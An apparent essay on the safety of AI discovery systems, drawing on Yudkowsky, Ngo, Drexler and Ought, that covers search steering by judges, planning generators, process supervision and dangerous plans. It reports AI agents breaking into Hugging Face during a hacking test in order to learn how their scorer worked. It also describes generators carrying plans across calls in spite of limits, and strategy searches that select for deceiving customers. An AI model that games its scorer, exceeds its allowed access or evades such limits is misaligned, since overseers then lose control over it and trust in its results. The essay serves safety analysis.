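$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.6}\right)^{10} \approx 18,$$

so about 95% of the programs use A, although the hard check gave no reason to prefer it.

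A difference in score can outweigh the judge. Suppose the archive draws each program with a probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is its score and T the temperature. A pre-filter with pass rates $r_A$ and $r_B$ then has the same effect as giving every program that uses A a bonus of

$$T\,\ln\frac{r_A}{r_B}$$

points, or about 0.29T in this example. If B's programs score higher by more than that, B gains ground in spite of the judge. An engineer who has measured the two pass rates can therefore state the judge's influence in the same units as the score.

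FunSearch's archive rules would weaken the effect if the two methods scored differently on individual tests. FunSearch would then store their programs in separate clusters and choose between clusters by score, regardless of how many programs each contains.

Letting some candidates skip the judge, as Janus does, helps only a little. If a fifth of them go straight to the test, the effective pass rates become 84% and 68%, and after ten rounds A still accounts for 89% of the programs. Running a few islands without the pre-filter is a more informative remedy. It takes more tests, but if those islands produce the same kinds of program as the others, the judge probably made little difference.

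Steering mainly affects why the search went where it did. If the judge favours a property that the score doesn't measure, steering also affects what the system selects for. A pre-filter can have this second effect without any planning, so it is hard to say whether the preference counts as an aim.

Yudkowsky's remarks about cats suggest a way to tell which parts of a system are shaped by its aim. He says that when a cat fails to catch a mouse, parts all over its brain may get adjusted. No single adjusted part needs to carry out a search, but together they help catch mice because past failures shaped them. A part that such failures never change doesn't belong to this loop of failure and adjustment, and he thinks the visual cortex may be an example.

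By this test, a judge that engineers keep retraining on the search's results is part of the loop that raises a discovery system's score. A frozen embedding filter isn't, though it may steer the search by accident. Looking for something that plans inside the judge would be the wrong way to determine whether it's part of the loop.

Ought makes a related point about MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi without being told the rules. It has three neural networks. One turns observations into a state, one predicts the next state, and one estimates the value of a state and suggests moves. Training adjusts all three together to get high rewards, so the "states" needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise, even though the networks look like separate parts with readable jobs.

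Ought expects constant pressure to train whole systems this way, because doing so nearly always improves the chosen measure. In a discovery system, this would mean training the generator and the judge together on the final score. The hard check would be as readable as before, but "only ranks candidates" would no longer describe the judge well.

### A generator that plans

The premise that strong results don't require a model that plans looks weaker now than it did in 2021. Vesper's generator is a coding agent, and Ax-Prover lets the model's own reasoning steer the search. Levent Alpöge found the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a general-purpose language model that is nothing like the shallow mind Yudkowsky imagined.

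People who read a scoring rule can learn what earns a pass, but not what a generator will do to get one, because a model that can plan how to solve a task can also plan how to deal with the check. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

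Here too, the valid results remain valid, but people can no longer infer the generator's aim from the check's. They therefore lose much of their ability to explain why the search explored the candidates it did.

Richard Ngo thought an AI trained to prove theorems could far surpass people at it without acquiring goals about the real world. As evidence, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* cites the history of AI, in which systems far less general than people expected have solved several "grand challenges", including chess. Yudkowsky replied that skills overlap more than they seem to. Training a system to drive red cars also teaches it to drive blue cars, and he thinks proving theorems and manipulating people may have more in common than Ngo supposes.

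There is some evidence both that a narrow AI system can be very useful and that skill at one task can come with skill at others. AlphaFold became extremely useful to biologists although it could do little besides predict molecular structures. But many of the models that now write proofs can also write software and use a computer.

One response is to limit what a generator can carry from one call to the next. If every call starts afresh, the generator can keep the next step of a multi-round plan only in the archive, which people can inspect. They can also delete comments from stored programs so that the generator can't leave notes for later calls.

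Yudkowsky considers such limits an obvious precaution, but not enough to make the problem safe. Information about earlier events can leak through whatever the model can still see, such as the structure of a stored program. Ngo suggested training models on tasks where a long attention span has no benefit, so that they never develop one. Yudkowsky pointed to a model trained on passages of about 380 tokens that turned out to handle about 4,000.

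The limits also make the search less efficient. FunSearch, with its short prompts, needs millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve, whose prompts include much more, needs thousands. AlphaEvolve's better models account for some of that difference, so it is unknown how many of the extra samples are due to short prompts.

Developers can also train the generator with process supervision, which rewards a step if a reviewer considers it sensible beforehand, whatever score it leads to later. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that people now also call this MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). A generator trained this way earns no reward for a trick whose only benefit is a higher final score, unless the reviewer approves of it.

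Some of the best discoveries look wrong before they are tested. A reviewer might well have rejected the counterintuitive circuit that AlphaEvolve designed for Google's AI chips. With outcome supervision, engineers could judge the circuit by whether it worked.

### Plans that are dangerous whatever produced them

Yudkowsky also argues that a readable aim wouldn't be enough to make a system safe, even if the system did no planning. He imagines a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind and outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. Anyone can state its aim in one sentence, but it would still output instructions for building machines that kill the programmers if that would lead to more paperclips.

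The Alignment Newsletter summarises this reply as "It is the plan itself that is risky". A plan made for a goal slightly different from the intended one can be disastrous if nobody understands it. Nate Soares noted that some readers would see a difference between writing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that there is one, but said a system that only writes plans is "one line of outer shell command away" from one that acts.

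The objection is that people can read the rule the system uses to select outputs, but the rule leaves out things they care about. How much that matters depends on what the output can do, so the omissions matter to very different degrees for a cap set, a scheduling rule and a business strategy.

The cap set is a list of 512 points, so it can do almost no harm, and the specification covers everything a mathematician wants from it. The program that produced the list is riskier, because someone has to run it and it could in principle attack the computer. Users can run the program in isolation, keep only the points and check them on another machine.

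The scheduling rule acts on the world only by ranking machines, but its effects can go beyond the score. When a job would use the same fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory, the formula reduces to −(2c + 2). A job that would take 90% of both resources on one machine and 10% on another scores −3.8 on the first and −2.2 on the second, so the rule sends it to the emptier machine. A company that wanted to empty some machines and switch them off to save power might not want this. A reader can tell from the formula, without running the rule, that it favors emptier machines.

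Its evaluator also replayed past workloads, which the search couldn't influence. Yudkowsky saw a similar advantage in an AI that only analyses observations it didn't help produce. He called this "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", where an AI must also plan experiments.

Suppose a system generates a million business strategies and keeps those that a simulation predicts will reach a profit target within five years. A strategy can include prices, contracts, lobbying and dismissals, but the target covers none of these. Suppose also that one strategy in a hundred depends on deceiving customers, and that 1% of the deceptive strategies and 0.01% of the honest ones reach the target. Then 100 deceptive strategies and 99 honest ones pass. A strategy picked at random from those that pass is deceptive about half the time, even though no model had a hidden goal.

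These numbers are invented, and if deception didn't help to reach the target, the share would stay at 1%. But people use such a search to find strategies that are unusually good at reaching the target, and breaking a rule that the check doesn't mention is one way to do that. The company could add a rule against deception, but it would need a hard check or a learned judge to detect it. The result is also less credible, because the profit figure is only a prediction and nobody can wait five years to test each strategy.

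Ngo suggested limiting such a system to a short, high-level plan, which leaves less room for harmful details. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily write a safe program that outputs a high-level plan for saving the world, because it could just print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He argued that if a plan is useful because it was hard to find, finding it took a detailed understanding of the world, and the plan may depend on things its readers can't see.

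Some results from discovery systems, such as the cap set and the scheduling rule, are hard to find but easy to check, which partly answers Yudkowsky's point. His point still holds for outputs that are as hard to check as to find, and a five-year business strategy is much closer to those.

Drexler proposes not handing over such broad tasks. He discusses the worry that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He points out that medical research consists of many different tasks, and that law and ethics already require human oversight of experiments and treatments. AI could take over the individual tasks while people, with help from other AI systems, decide which plans to carry out. A company could divide its strategy in the same way, with separate services proposing prices, contracts and hiring plans and a manager approving each.

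Drexler admits there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services might interact in ways that resemble a single agent. Three proposals that each look harmless could deceive customers when combined, so someone has to review the whole strategy as well as its parts.

Ought's process-based business adviser would offer only actions that a human supervisor, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools, considers good in advance. This rules out the deceptive strategies as long as the supervisor recognises the deception. It also rules out any strategy that works for reasons the supervisor can't follow, which a competitor that selects by predicted profit alone could use.
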